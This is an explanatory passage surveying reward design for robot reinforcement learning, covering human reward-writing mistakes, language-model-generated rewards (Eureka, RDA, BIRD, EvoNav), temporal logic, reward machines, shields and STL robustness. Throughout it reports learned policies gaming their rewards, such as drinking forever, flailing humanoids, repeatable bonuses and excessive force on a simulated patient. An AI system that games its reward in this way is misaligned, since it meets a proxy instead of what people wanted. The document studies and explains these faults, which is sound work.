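The participants spoke their thoughts aloud, and the transcripts suggest why so many rewards were wrong. Most participants (83%) decided how good it was to be in each state and wrote down a number to match. Only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over a run.

Participant P25 reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best, that being both was worst, and that relieving thirst mattered more than relieving hunger. P25 therefore set the reward to −1.0 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty, and 1.0 for being neither. This ranks the states sensibly, but a robot that stands at the water and keeps drinking earns 0.3 at every step while it stays hungry.

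Suppose the food is nine steps away, the longest distance on the study's smaller grid, and the robot happens to reach it before becoming thirsty. The robot has a 0.1 probability of becoming thirsty at each step, so thirst returns on average at the tenth meal.

| Part of the trip | Steps | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Walk to the food, hungry but not thirsty | 9 | 2.7 |
| Eat until thirst returns | 10 | 8.65 |
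| Walk back, hungry and thirsty | 9 | −9 |
| Drink | 1 | 0.3 |
| **Total** | 29 | 2.65 |

Drinking for the same 29 steps earns 8.7. The lucky trip, in which the robot reaches the food without becoming thirsty, happens only 39% of the time (0.9⁹). The best policy under this reward is to drink forever. Under the true objective, the trip earns 10 and drinking earns nothing.

P23's reward, [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0], has a milder version of the fault that appears only in some layouts. Drinking earns 0.5 per step. With food three steps from the water, a lucky trip averages 0.67 per step, and fetching food is still better when unlucky trips are included. With food nine steps away, even a lucky trip averages only 0.48, so the robot stays at the water. P23 was one of the few who saw the danger. They remarked that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was "not the way to go" because the robot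 would collect it at the water, but the reward they submitted still gave 0.5 for that state.

P25 and P23 made the same mistake as the designer of the football robot that kept touching the ball. This is striking because they had research experience and only had to choose four numbers for a task on a grid. However, Hungry Thirsty is a single artificial task, and this error may be more likely in it than in most tasks because drinking is necessary and can be repeated without limit.

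Booth and colleagues recommend writing one reward to record the task and a second, which can change with the algorithm, to aid learning. They also suggest trying more structured ways to write rewards, such as finite state machines.

### Handing the loop to a language model

A language model that can write code can also write a reward function. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, used GPT-4 to automate the whole loop:

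1. The model reads a description of the task and the simulator's source code, with any existing reward removed. It writes 16 candidate reward functions.
2. A standard learning algorithm trains a policy on each candidate that runs.
3. The program measures each policy with a task score, such as the success rate, and keeps the best candidate.
4. The model reads that candidate, its score, and a record of how each term in the reward changed during training. It then writes 16 revised versions.

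For each task, Ma and colleagues ran five searches of five rounds each, generating 400 candidate rewards. They tested the method on 29 simulated tasks with 10 kinds of robot. On 83% of the tasks, the resulting rewards produced higher task scores than rewards written by the experts who had designed the tasks.

Eureka also improved rewards that people had written, even poor ones. Ma and colleagues suggest that designers generally know which quantities matter but are worse at combining them into a reward. That fits what Booth and colleagues observed, since P25 recognized that thirst mattered but chose the wrong reward for relieving it.

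Even when a language model writes the reward, someone must still specify what the robot should achieve. Eureka keeps whichever reward produces the highest task score, so the score becomes the proxy, and the search can exploit any fault in it. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a task score may not match what people want. They tried replacing it with a person's written comments on how a simulated humanoid ran. When 20 people compared videos, a large majority preferred the humanoid trained with the comments, which ran a little slower but more steadily than the one trained for the best score.

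### Faults in the first draft

The search matters because a model's first draft can be worse than no shaping. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had a model write shaping rewards for grid navigation tasks. On a small grid with lava, robots succeeded in 64.4% of runs with the task's sparse reward alone and in 38.2% with the model's first draft added.

The model repeatedly made two mistakes. It wrote bonuses that the robot could collect again and again until they outweighed the reward for finishing, and it misinterpreted the simulator's variables. People make the first mistake too. The researchers had supplied a way to avoid it by letting the reward function store information during a run, so it could give a bonus only the first time the robot picked up a key.

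The proposed remedy is a short trial run followed by automatic checks. For example, the program warns the model if the average reward is above 0.5 while the success rate is below 20%, which suggests that the robot is earning reward without doing the task. The model then revises the reward, up to three times. On a task that requires finding a key and opening a door, success rose from 2.3% without shaping to 97.6%. On a harder task with a key and a corridor, it rose from 31.2% with the first draft to 86.7%. On the lava grid it reached 54.4%, still below the result without shaping.

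The checks explain only part of the improvement, because the revising model also received a list of common faults that the model writing the first draft had not seen. Wang and colleagues later supplied the same list and the same description of the simulator for both drafting and revising, and compared the two using three language models on two tasks. None of the six differences was statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

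### Judging behaviour from video

A success rate records whether the robot finished its task, but not how. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026), a simulated humanoid has to walk to a package, stand behind it and push it to a target. Eureka found a reward that solved the task, but the humanoid threw the package instead of pushing it.

Their own system, RDA, adds a model that analyzes video. It first splits the instruction into subtasks, such as placing both hands on the back of the box. After each round of training, it reviews recordings of each policy, scores every subtask from 0 to 1, and describes what went wrong. RDA keeps the reward with the highest average score and revises it to address the faults.

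In an early round, the humanoid moved the package by leaning on it with its torso. The model noticed the weak hand contact and changed the reward for forward motion to:

forward reward × contact of the less engaged hand

With this change from a weighted sum to a product, forward motion adds no reward unless both hands are on the box. Under the weighted sum, enough forward motion could make up for missing hand contact.

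RDA had already reached full success on this task when its behaviour scored only 0.30 for following the instruction. Three or four revisions raised the score to 0.68, compared with 0.28 for Eureka. Across four humanoid tasks, RDA averaged 0.70 on the same measure and Eureka averaged 0.47, though Eureka's success rate was slightly higher than RDA's 0.42.

Another language model assigned these scores for following the instruction from video. This kind of test favours a system that selects its rewards in much the same way, and it would miss any fault that neither model can detect. The package example is convincing because throwing is easy to tell from pushing, but the average score is less convincing.

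RDA also writes rewards that conflict with one another. In a basketball task, the reward for catching the ball discouraged the robot from throwing it. Lee and colleagues suggest telling the policy which subtask it is on.

### Comparing automated methods

Each of these systems uses its own tasks, language model and training method, so their results are hard to compare. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) introduces BIRD, a benchmark that runs published methods inside one program. The same language model writes all the rewards, and within each group of tasks the same learning algorithm trains all the policies.

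The researchers compared six methods on 21 simulated tasks, including tabletop manipulation, patient care, and humanoid walking and crawling. REvolve, which keeps several groups of candidates instead of a single winner, did best overall, though RDA beat it on the humanoid tasks. No other method consistently outperformed the rest.

They also switched 30 individual design choices on and off in up to three of the methods. Only four clearly helped:

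- keeping the version of the policy that earned the most under its own reward during training, instead of the last version
- summarising the feedback for the model
- ranking candidates by task success
- showing the model the last four turns of its own work

The feedback on individual reward terms that Eureka relies on was not among them. Ma and colleagues had found that removing this feedback lowered Eureka's average score by 28.6% on one group of tasks. The newer experiments used other tasks and a much stronger language model, so the results don't conflict, but the feedback evidently doesn't always help.

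Repeated revision generally did not bring the rewards closer to each task's expert-written reference reward. Over five rounds on the tabletop tasks, the distance between them, measured in a way that ignores potential-based shaping, fell reliably in 1 of 40 combinations of method and task and rose reliably in 10. Closeness to the reference reward also didn't predict a better score.

### High scores for strange behaviour

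To see what high scores looked like, two of the paper's authors rated 257 video clips for whether the robot completed the task and whether it did so naturally. They didn't know which method had produced each clip.

Nine of the 67 learned humanoid policies in the sample earned more than 75% of the reference reward. The raters judged all nine unnatural, and the robots flailed on walking and crawling tasks.

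The strange behaviour could have arisen because training missed a normal solution that would have scored higher. To check this, the researchers wrote two policies by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place. Both earned about as much reference reward as the learned policies. The fault is therefore in the reference reward, which experts wrote and which several of the automated methods used to choose among their candidates.

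In a worse case, from the care tasks, a simulated robot arm had to scratch a patient's itch. Its policy scored well on the reference reward, but at one point the robot pressed the patient's arm with a force of more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. The policy did badly on the benchmark's second reward, which is meant to represent the patient's preferences.

Both raters were authors who knew the purpose of the study, which is a weakness. They also agreed less about naturalness (a correlation of 0.54) than about completion (0.83). There was little doubt that the humanoids looked unnatural, since 70 of their 73 naturalness ratings were the lowest possible. Unnatural motion was less common elsewhere. Across the whole sample, the raters judged that 75 clips clearly completed the task, and 11 of those looked clearly unnatural to them.

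The ratings also show where video is a poor guide. The table gives the correlation between the raters' completion marks and the benchmark's score, and the average of each on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Tasks | Correlation | Average human mark | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop manipulation | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Simple simulated robots | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Care for a patient | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.24 |
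| Humanoids | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.33 |

The two low correlations have different causes. On the care tasks, the raters were too generous because the camera often couldn't show whether the tool was touching the patient. On the humanoid tasks, they were stricter than the benchmark because they didn't accept hopping as walking. Their ratings of the video were probably more accurate than the benchmark's scores on these tasks.

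On weak and middling policies, a language model judging the same kind of clips came about as close to the benchmark score as people did. On high-scoring policies, its average error rose to about 0.42, while the human raters' error stayed near 0.23. Faults in the benchmark may explain some of the model's error, but people's ratings of the same policies were much closer to the benchmark. A system that relies on such a judge may therefore lose useful feedback once its policies become good.

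Even so, video judges were useful in the search. The researchers added a few simple choices to RDA, and the resulting method ranked above every published method except REvolve, even though it never used the benchmark's score or reference reward. A version that ranked candidates by the reference reward instead came first. However, the methods were compared on benchmark scores, and neither version consistently combined success with natural movement on the care and humanoid tasks.

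### Model-written rewards for moving through crowds

Zhao, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *EvoNav*, applied the automated loop to robot navigation. Their robot crosses a simulated square, 12 metres on a side, among up to 20 moving people. Training a full policy for every candidate reward would be slow, so EvoNav tests candidates in three stages:

1. A language model writes eight rewards and evolves them for 10 generations without training any policy. The program checks how closely each reward's ranking of recorded trajectories matches a ranking by fixed rules.
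2. The program trains small policies briefly, and the model revises the rewards according to the results. This happens 16 times.
3. The program trains full policies for 10 million steps each, with three rounds of revision.

The comparison below is with CrowdNav++, an existing method with a hand-written reward. Both robots used the same neural network design. In the harder setting, people varied in size and speed and could change their destinations midway.

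| | Hand-written, harder | EvoNav, harder | Hand-written, easier | EvoNav, easier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 89.35% | 93.22% | 94.03% | 95.61% |
| Collided | 7.88% | 4.47% | 4.88% | 4.01% |
| Ran out of time | 2.77% | 2.31% | 1.09% | 0.38% |
| Time spent in people's predicted paths | 4.18% | 7.71% | 3.06% | 8.89% |
| Average closest distance to a person | 0.44 m | 0.42 m | 0.43 m | 0.40 m |

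EvoNav's robot arrived more often and hit fewer people, but it spent about two to three times as long intruding on the places where people were about to walk. Rewards from Eureka and another automated method, CARD, also produced more intrusion than the hand-written reward, at 7.26% and 7.20% in the harder setting. The paper presents intrusion as a secondary measure and describes EvoNav's robot as staying farther from crowds, but these figures don't support that description.

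The first-stage score helps explain the result. Its rules put success first, then progress, then collisions, and omit personal space. Taken literally, they also rank a robot that gets further and hits someone above one that hangs back safely, much as most of the published driving rewards ranked a crash above staying parked. In the later stages, the language model receives the figures for intrusion and distance, but no rule sets how much success they should outweigh. A designer who cares about personal space would have to choose that weighting, just as they would when writing a reward by hand.

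The paper also prints the simple reward that the search started from, and it contains errors. Its progress term should reward the robot for approaching the goal, but as printed it equals twice the robot's previous distance from its starting point, minus twice the length of its last step. A robot standing still 5 metres from where it started would earn 10 at every step, as much as for reaching the goal. The code also uses one of the robot's position coordinates as the robot's radius, so it would detect both arrivals and collisions incorrectly. If the researchers ran the code as printed, the search succeeded despite starting from a badly faulty reward. Otherwise, the errors are only in the published version, where other designers could still copy them.

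The size of the improvement is also uncertain. In a separate comparison of language models, the paper gives success rates of 91.2% for EvoNav and 84.3% for CrowdNav++. These rates differ from the main results, and the paper doesn't explain why.

In all these tests, the simulated people avoided one another but ignored the robot, so the robot could move into someone's path without affecting that person unless the two collided. Real people would often stop or swerve, which might prevent some collisions but would also inconvenience them in a way the simulator doesn't reproduce.

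## Tasks that depend on the past, and the automata that track them

A robot stands at S in a three-cell corridor, A–S–B, and has to visit A and then B. At S it should go left if it hasn't visited A and right if it has. If its state records only its position, a deterministic policy must choose the same direction at S every time, so the robot either shuttles between S and A forever or goes to B without having visited A. Choosing the direction at S by coin toss would complete the task eventually, but in 7 moves on average instead of 3.

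State-based rewards have the same limitation. Suppose reaching B earns 10 and ends the run, each visit to A earns a smaller reward, and γ = 0.9. The returns are:

| Reward per visit to A | Straight to B | A once, then B | A again and again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9.1 | 5.3 |
| 1.9 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 10.1 | 10.5 |

Visiting A once and then B is better than going straight to B only if the reward at A is more than 1.9, but in that case never going to B is even better. Changing the rewards or the discount factor moves the threshold but doesn't make visiting A once and then B the best option.

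The problem can be solved with one bit of memory that is 0 until the robot visits A and 1 afterwards. The robot can then treat S before A and S after A as different states, and a reward of 1 for reaching B with the bit at 1 makes the right behaviour optimal. Ng and colleagues did much the same in their grid experiment when they added the flags collected to the state. What the robot needs to remember is less obvious for a longer task, but an automaton derived from a formula can specify it.

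### Tasks that no state-based reward captures

State-based rewards cannot express some tasks, even when the state contains everything that affects what happens next. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) consider three ways a designer might define a task: as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of runs. They prove that each kind includes tasks that no state-based reward captures.

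One of their examples works like this. A robot alternates between two rooms, and in each it switches on either a red or a green lamp. The designer doesn't mind which room gets which colour, as long as the colours differ. Let r₁ and g₁ be the total discounted rewards for always choosing red or always choosing green in room 1, and r₂ and g₂ the same for room 2. The four policies have these returns:

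- Acceptable: r₁ + g₂ and g₁ + r₂
- Unacceptable: r₁ + r₂ and g₁ + g₂

The two acceptable returns add up to r₁ + g₁ + r₂ + g₂, and so do the two unacceptable ones, so the acceptable policies cannot both score higher than both unacceptable ones. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) calls this the entailment case, because making the two acceptable policies optimal makes the other two optimal too.

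Here too, the designer could reward each change of colour if the state also held the colour of the last lamp. Abel and colleagues give a similar example on a grid, where the task is to keep moving in any one direction. Adding the previous direction to the state would make that task easy to reward.

To see how common such tasks are, Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in environments with about four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward, and the share of such sets grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. Random sets of policies don't much resemble robot tasks, so these results are weak evidence of how often a designer will run into the problem.

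Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that every deterministic policy is optimal under some state-based reward. For instance, the designer could give a reward of 1 whenever the robot does what the policy would do. But a designer who could write down the policy wouldn't need reinforcement learning. Skalse and Abate instead ask whether a reward ranks all policies correctly, since robots seldom learn the exact optimum.

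By that standard, they prove that a single reward can combine several objectives only as a weighted sum. Suppose a hospital robot serves two wards and the designer judges it by the ward it serves worse. Always serving ward 1 makes 10 deliveries there and none to ward 2, and always serving ward 2 does the reverse. Both policies score 0. A robot that tosses a coin each morning to choose a ward averages 5 deliveries to each and scores 5. But under any state-based reward, the coin-toss policy's return is the average of the other two, so it can't be higher than both.

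Limits on crashes pose the same difficulty. In the earlier example, no fixed penalty makes attempting one trip in ten better than both always attempting and always waiting.

Risk aversion is also hard to express. A designer might prefer a certain return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists handle such preferences by maximising the expected value of something like the logarithm of the payoff. Skalse and Abate prove that no state-based reward can do this for returns when γ is at least 0.5, because two rewards that rank every conceivable run in the same order must have returns that differ only by rescaling and shifting, and a logarithm does more than that. The underlying problem is again memory, since whether a gamble is worth taking can depend on how much the robot has already earned. A suitable reward may exist in a particular environment where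 few runs are possible, but it could fail elsewhere.

### When the right penalty depends on the environment

A reward that works in one environment may fail in another with slightly different probabilities. *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) shows this with a choice between two actions, which could stand for two routes. The narrow route always scrapes a wall once and then reaches the goal. The wide route usually reaches the goal cleanly, but with probability p the robot slips and gets stuck against a wall forever. The designer wants the highest probability of reaching the goal without touching a wall. That probability is zero on the narrow route and 1 − p on the wide one, so the wide route is better whenever p is below 1.

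The goal earns 1, each step against a wall costs r, and γ = 0.8. The returns are:

Narrow route: −r + 0.8

Wide route: 0.8(1 − p) − pr/(1 − 0.8) = 0.8(1 − p) − 5pr

The wide route has the higher return when r(1 − 5p) is greater than 0.8p. At p = 0.1, this holds for any penalty r above 0.16. When p is 0.2 or more, the left side is zero or negative, so no penalty gives the wide route the higher return.

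| Penalty r | Narrow route | Wide route, p = 0.1 | Wide route, p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| 1 | −0.20 | 0.22 | −0.94 |
| 10 | −9.20 | −4.28 | −14.44 |

A contact penalty tuned on a dry floor could lead the robot to scrape the wall on a wet one, and raising the penalty would make this worse. The reward penalizes every step of contact, while the designer cares only whether contact ever happens. Adding a bit that records the first contact fixes this, because the reward can then apply the penalty once. Ending the run at the first contact would also work, so the problem arises only where runs continue after a collision. Littman and colleagues concede that the example is somewhat contrived but say they have seen the same thing in larger, more natural problems.

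### Writing the task in temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) lets the designer state the task without choosing any rewards. Its formulas consist of propositions, which are facts that are true or false at each step, such as "the robot is at A". The designer also needs a labelling function, which lists the propositions that are true in each state. Besides "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬), LTL has operators for time:

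- **F p** ("eventually p"): p is true now or at some later step.
- **G p** ("always p"): p is true now and at every later step.
- **p U q** ("p until q"): q is true at some step, and p is true at every step before it.

With O for touching an obstacle, "visit A, then B, and never touch an obstacle" becomes:

F(A ∧ F B) ∧ G ¬O

The first part requires the robot to visit A and eventually reach B from there. The second requires it to avoid obstacles throughout.

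To write the formula, the designer must settle details that the English leaves open. This formula allows the robot to pass through B before reaching A, provided it returns to B afterwards. The designer can forbid this by adding ¬B U A ("not B until A"). LTL also strictly describes runs that never end, so G ¬O would require the robot to avoid obstacles forever, even after finishing. For a delivery that ends at B, the designer can apply the formula to the finite run instead, but endless tasks such as patrols need separate treatment.

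*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that LTL and rewards can each produce rankings of policies that the other can't. If neither the policy nor the environment involves chance, an LTL formula is either true or false of each policy, so it can't rank three policies as first, second and third. A weighted reward could rank a fast, a slow and a very slow route this way. Both formalisms also struggle with an instruction such as "always be able to return to the start". Skalse and Abate observe that LTL describes what happens in a run, not what could have happened. A state-based reward can capture the instruction only if the designer works out in advance which states allow a return.

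Plain LTL is also sensitive to small errors in estimated probabilities. If a robot has a 0.001 probability of leaving a safe area at each step, it will almost certainly leave eventually, so the probability of "always safe" is 0. If the risk at each step is exactly zero, that probability is 1. No finite number of trials can distinguish the two cases. Littman and colleagues therefore propose geometric LTL (GLTL), in which each operator has a fixed probability of expiring at every step, with an effect similar to discounting. If "always" expires with probability 0.1 per step, the robot satisfies the formula about 99% of the time, and a small error in the estimated risk changes that figure only slightly.

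### From a formula to an automaton

Standard programs translate an LTL formula into an automaton, a finite machine that records how much of the task the robot has done. For the formula above, applied to finite runs in which A, B and obstacles don't overlap, four states are enough:

| Automaton state | Robot reaches A | Robot reaches B | Robot touches an obstacle | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
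| Need A (start) | Need B | Need A | Failed | Need A |
| Need B | Need B | Done | Failed | Need B |
| Done | Done | Done | Done | Done |
| Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed |

"Done" is the accepting state. The run ends there, so nothing later can undo it. The automaton now stores the bit of memory from the corridor by being in either "Need A" or "Need B".

The robot needs to know both where it is and what it still has to do. The product MDP combines the two. Suppose a pillar stands beside S in the corridor, and each move away from S hits it with probability 0.1. The designer builds the product as follows:

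1. Pair every position with every automaton state. The positions are A, S, B and the pillar, which gives 4 × 4 = 16 pairs, though the robot can reach only six of them.
2. Start at (S, Need A).
3. For each action, take the probabilities of the new positions from the original MDP. The label of the new position determines the new automaton state.
4. Mark every pair that contains "Done" as accepting.

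If δ is the automaton's transition table and L the labelling function, step 3 says:

P((s′, q′) | (s, q), a) = P(s′ | s, a) if q′ = δ(q, L(s′)), and 0 otherwise

From (S, Need A), moving left leads to (A, Need B) with probability 0.9 and to (pillar, Failed) with probability 0.1. From (A, Need B), the robot returns to (S, Need B), where moving right leads to (B, Done) with probability 0.9. An ordinary policy on these pairs can go left at S the first time and right the second. Software usually tracks the current automaton state during the run and gives it to the policy along with the robot's observations, rather than building the whole product.

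### Paying 1 for acceptance

The designer can now pay 1 when the robot first enters an accepting state and nothing otherwise. If the task is finite and γ = 1, every run that satisfies the formula returns 1 and every other run returns 0. The expected return is therefore:

1 × P(accepted) + 0 × P(not accepted) = P(accepted)

The policy with the highest return is the one most likely to satisfy the specification. Balakrishnan and colleagues prove this for runs with a time limit. The reward can be any positive size because it only multiplies the probability, so there are no weights to tune. In the corridor, going to A and then B succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Visiting B first adds another risky move away from S and lowers the probability to 0.729.

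The equality holds only if the reward is not discounted. Discounting made the risky route beside the stairwell look better than the safe one. Without it, the same reward gives 0.7 for the risky route and 1 for the safe one.

Without discounting, a run of 8 steps counts the same as one of 800. A designer who cares about speed has to either set a time limit or accept some discounting, which makes the robot somewhat less reliable. The reward is also still sparse, so designers often add more frequent rewards based on the automaton.

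### Reward machines

A reward machine is an automaton that gives a reward on each transition. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of a robot that fetches coffee and takes it to an office without stepping on any decorations. The machine starts in a state where nothing is rewarded. It moves to another state when the robot picks up the coffee, and reaching the office from there gives a reward of 1. In either state, stepping on a decoration ends the run.

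Unlike a plain task automaton, a reward machine can assign different rewards to different outcomes. It can also prevent a robot from collecting the same bonus repeatedly. For the football robot that kept touching the ball, a two-state machine could reward only the first touch.

A reward machine's number of states limits what it can remember. A single machine that rewards only the first visit to each of 10 tomatoes, in any order, needs to distinguish 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sets of visited tomatoes. No reward machine can keep an unlimited count, such as how many times the robot has passed a door.

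Because the designer writes the machine, the learning program can look inside it and reuse experience. Suppose the robot in the corridor moves from S to B before it has visited A, and earns nothing. The program can work out what the same move would have earned in every other machine state:

| Machine state at S | Move to B | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Need A (actual) | Stay in "Need A" | 0 |
| Need B (imagined) | Enter "Done" | 1 |

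The program adds both rows to its training data, so the robot learns that going right is worth 1 after visiting A, even though it has never been to A. The method works with algorithms such as Q-learning, which can learn from actions that the current policy didn't choose. Toro Icarte and colleagues found that using the machine's structure in ways like this let robots learn from less experience, both on grids and in continuous control tasks.

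*Adversarial Attacks to Reward Machine-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that the imagined data is valid because the machine's state has no effect on how the robot moves. That would not hold if, say, carrying the coffee slowed the robot down and the robot's ordinary state didn't include whether it had the coffee.

### Shields

With either acceptance rewards or penalties, the robot can make dangerous mistakes while it learns. A shield prevents these mistakes by blocking the actions that would cause them. In Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues' *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), the designer writes a safety formula specifying what must never happen, and the shield enforces it from the first step of training. The reward then only has to cover the rest of the task.

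To build a shield, a program combines an automaton for the safety formula with a simplified model of the environment. It treats the result as a game between the robot and the environment, and finds every state from which the robot can stay safe whatever the environment does within the model. The shield permits every action that keeps the robot within that set of states, and no others. It can list the permitted actions before the robot chooses, or replace the chosen action afterwards if it isn't permitted.

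The hard part for a shield is acting early enough. Suppose a car moves 3 cells per step towards a cliff, with 5 free cells ahead, and can slow by 1 cell per step. If it brakes now, it covers 2 + 1 = 3 more cells and stops in time. If it holds its speed for one more step, it covers 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 and goes over the edge. The shield has to block the second choice even though the car wouldn't fall until its third step. A rule that checked only the next position would intervene too late.

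The guarantee holds only if the model includes everything the real environment might do. If worn brakes slow the car by less than the model assumes, it can still go over. But including every possibility can also prevent the robot from doing its task. In the corridor, any move away from S might hit the pillar, so a strict shield would keep the robot at S for ever. Maximising the acceptance probability would send it out with an 81% chance of success. The right choice depends on how bad it is to hit the pillar, which the formula doesn't specify.

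### Robots that follow formulas unseen in training

The methods so far train a new policy for each formula. Jackermeier and Abate (2024), in *DeepLTL*, train a single policy that can follow formulas it has never met. During training, the robot receives random sequences of things to reach and things to avoid, such as "reach yellow while avoiding blue, then reach green". When a user supplies a formula, the program:

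1. translates it into an automaton;
2. finds the paths through the automaton that lead to acceptance;
3. turns each path into a sequence like those used in training;
4. follows the sequence with the highest estimated value, and chooses again whenever the automaton changes state.

The program compares whole sequences, so it can head for a yellow zone instead of a green one if the path to the green one passes too close to something forbidden. Jackermeier and Abate compared it with two earlier methods on 16 complex finite formulas. The table gives the range of success rates across the formulas in each environment.

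| Environment | LTL2Action | GCRL-LTL | DeepLTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid of letters | 41–79% | 82–100% | 97–100% |
| Robot among coloured zones | 14–93% | 85–89% | 90–98% |
| Plane with overlapping regions | 7–100% | 0–82% | 86–100% |

In the coloured-zone environment, DeepLTL also took 23% to 42% fewer steps than GCRL-LTL, which completes one part of the task at a time without looking ahead.

Unlike the acceptance reward, DeepLTL's training reward gives 1 for completing a sequence and −1 for touching something forbidden. Without discounting, an attempt with a 40% chance of success and a 60% chance of a violation has an expected return of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. Waiting returns 0, so the robot would do better to wait, even though waiting never satisfies the formula. The same fault made a robot stand still under a large crash penalty. It matters only for tasks that the robot is likely to fail,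 and the success rates above suggest that few of the test formulas were that hard.

In *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (2026), Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues improved on DeepLTL with StructLTL, which represents each step of a sequence as a short logical formula. They tested it on navigation tasks where entering a purple zone made all the green zones disappear. On the three tasks that most needed planning ahead, StructLTL succeeded in 92–94% of runs, DeepLTL in 78–89%, and GenZ-LTL, the method from *One Subgoal at a Time* (2025), in 49–65%.

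The gap was wider in a simulated warehouse, where the robot had to satisfy several conditions at once, such as being in region A while carrying both a crate and a vase. After training on combinations of at most two conditions, StructLTL completed tasks with new combinations of three in 77–97% of runs, compared with 4–78% for DeepLTL.

These systems use a fixed list of propositions, so a user can't name a new position. *PlatoLTL* (Cloete, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2026) lets propositions take numbers, as in "the gripper is at (x, y, z)". A simulated four-legged robot followed finite formulas with new structures and new numbers in 94.9–99.7% of runs. A simulated arm almost never succeeded at picking up and placing cubes until the researchers added potential-based shaping, which raised its success rates to 75.7–97.1%.

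An automaton can also guide a robot that learns without any reward. *Composing Learned Robot Behaviors with Temporal Logic at Runtime* (Zoellner, Manganaris and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy to imitate demonstrations and a network to predict the result of each proposed movement. The program then picks the movement most likely to advance the automaton. A simulated robot trained only on demonstrations of trips to a single goal visited five goals in order in every test. A simulated arm averaged 94.3% success across six kinds of compound instruction. A real arm completed all five trials of a task that required it to alternate between pouring to the left and to the right for three cycles. *ViTL* (2026) similarly uses an automaton to choose a robot's next target as the robot discovers objects in an unmapped space.

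Without a reward, the robot has no total to exploit, but there is also no optimal policy to prove theorems about. Zoellner and colleagues state that they can't guarantee success on every formula, because the program looks only one outcome ahead. It could, for example, choose the nearest way to advance the automaton and leave the robot somewhere from which it can't finish the task.

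## Rewards that measure how well a path satisfies a formula

An acceptance reward gives the same 0 to a robot that stops a centimetre short of its goal and to one that never moves. Signal temporal logic (STL) can distinguish them because it scores each run by its robustness, the margin by which the run satisfies or violates the formula. STL compares measured quantities, called signals, with thresholds, as in "the distance to the goal is less than 1 metre", whereas LTL uses true-or-false propositions. STL's operators can also have time bounds. F[0,3] p means that p is true at some point within the next 3 time steps, and G[0,3] p means that p is true at every step in that period.

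### Computing robustness

The robustness of a simple condition is the signal's distance from the threshold, and the other rules build on it:

| Formula | Robustness |
|---|---|
| d < c | c − d |
| not p | Minus the robustness of p |
| p and q | The lower of the two |
| p or q | The higher of the two |
| always p | The lowest robustness of p at any step within the time bound |
| eventually p | The highest robustness of p at any step within the time bound |

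Suppose a robot must come within 1 metre of its goal in 3 steps and always stay more than 0.5 metres from an obstacle:

F[0,3] (goal distance < 1) ∧ G[0,3] (obstacle distance > 0.5)

It takes the following path, with all distances in metres:

| Time step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to goal | 4.0 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Goal margin (1 − distance) | −3.0 | −1.5 | −0.2 | **0.6** |
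| Distance to obstacle | 2.0 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Obstacle margin (distance − 0.5) | 1.5 | **0.2** | 0.5 | 1.3 |

"Eventually" takes the highest goal margin, which is 0.6 at step 3. "Always" takes the lowest obstacle margin, which is 0.2 at step 1. "And" takes the lower of these, so the robustness is 0.2. This is positive, so the path satisfies the formula. The obstacle margin at step 1, when the robot passes the obstacle, determines the robustness by itself, so small changes to the other seven margins would not affect it.

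The score also works as a safety margin. Aksaray, Jones and colleagues explain in *Q-Learning for Robust Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2016) that a run with robustness 0.2 still satisfies its formula after any disturbance smaller than 0.2.

### Storing recent history in the state

Most reinforcement learning maximises a sum of rewards, but robustness is a minimum or maximum over a whole path. Using the robot's margin at each step as its reward can therefore favour the wrong path. For example, under the rule "always stay clear of the obstacle", a run with margins of 1, 1, 1 and −0.5 has a total reward of 2.5, while a run with a margin of 0.2 at all four steps has a total of 0.8. The first run has the higher total even though it breaks the rule at the last step.

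The best action can also depend on the past, as it did in the three-cell corridor, and on how many steps are left.

Aksaray and colleagues address these problems for formulas that place one time requirement inside another, such as "always visit A and B within the next 2 steps". They replace each state with the robot's last τ positions and call the result a τ-MDP. For this formula τ is 3, enough to check the inner requirement. They then approximate the maximum with a sum:

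max(x₁, …, xₙ) ≈ (1/β) log(e^(βx₁) + … + e^(βxₙ))

The approximation never underestimates and overestimates by at most (log n)/β. Removing the logarithm leaves a sum that Q-learning can handle. For an "eventually" formula, the robot receives a reward of e^(βx) at each step, where x is the robustness of the inner requirement over the stored positions. For an "always" formula, it receives −e^(−βx).

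Dropping the logarithm can change the best policy when results are random. Suppose one policy always reaches a robustness of 0.5 at its best moment, while another reaches 0.6 in half its runs and −1 in the rest. At β = 50, the value used in the experiments, the second policy's expected reward is e³⁰/2, about 74 times the first policy's e²⁵. The robot would choose the second policy, although it fails half the time and has an expected robustness of −0.2. The paper's proof that the learned policy is nearly optimal does not account for this. The "always" reward errs toward caution, because it weights bad runs very heavily.

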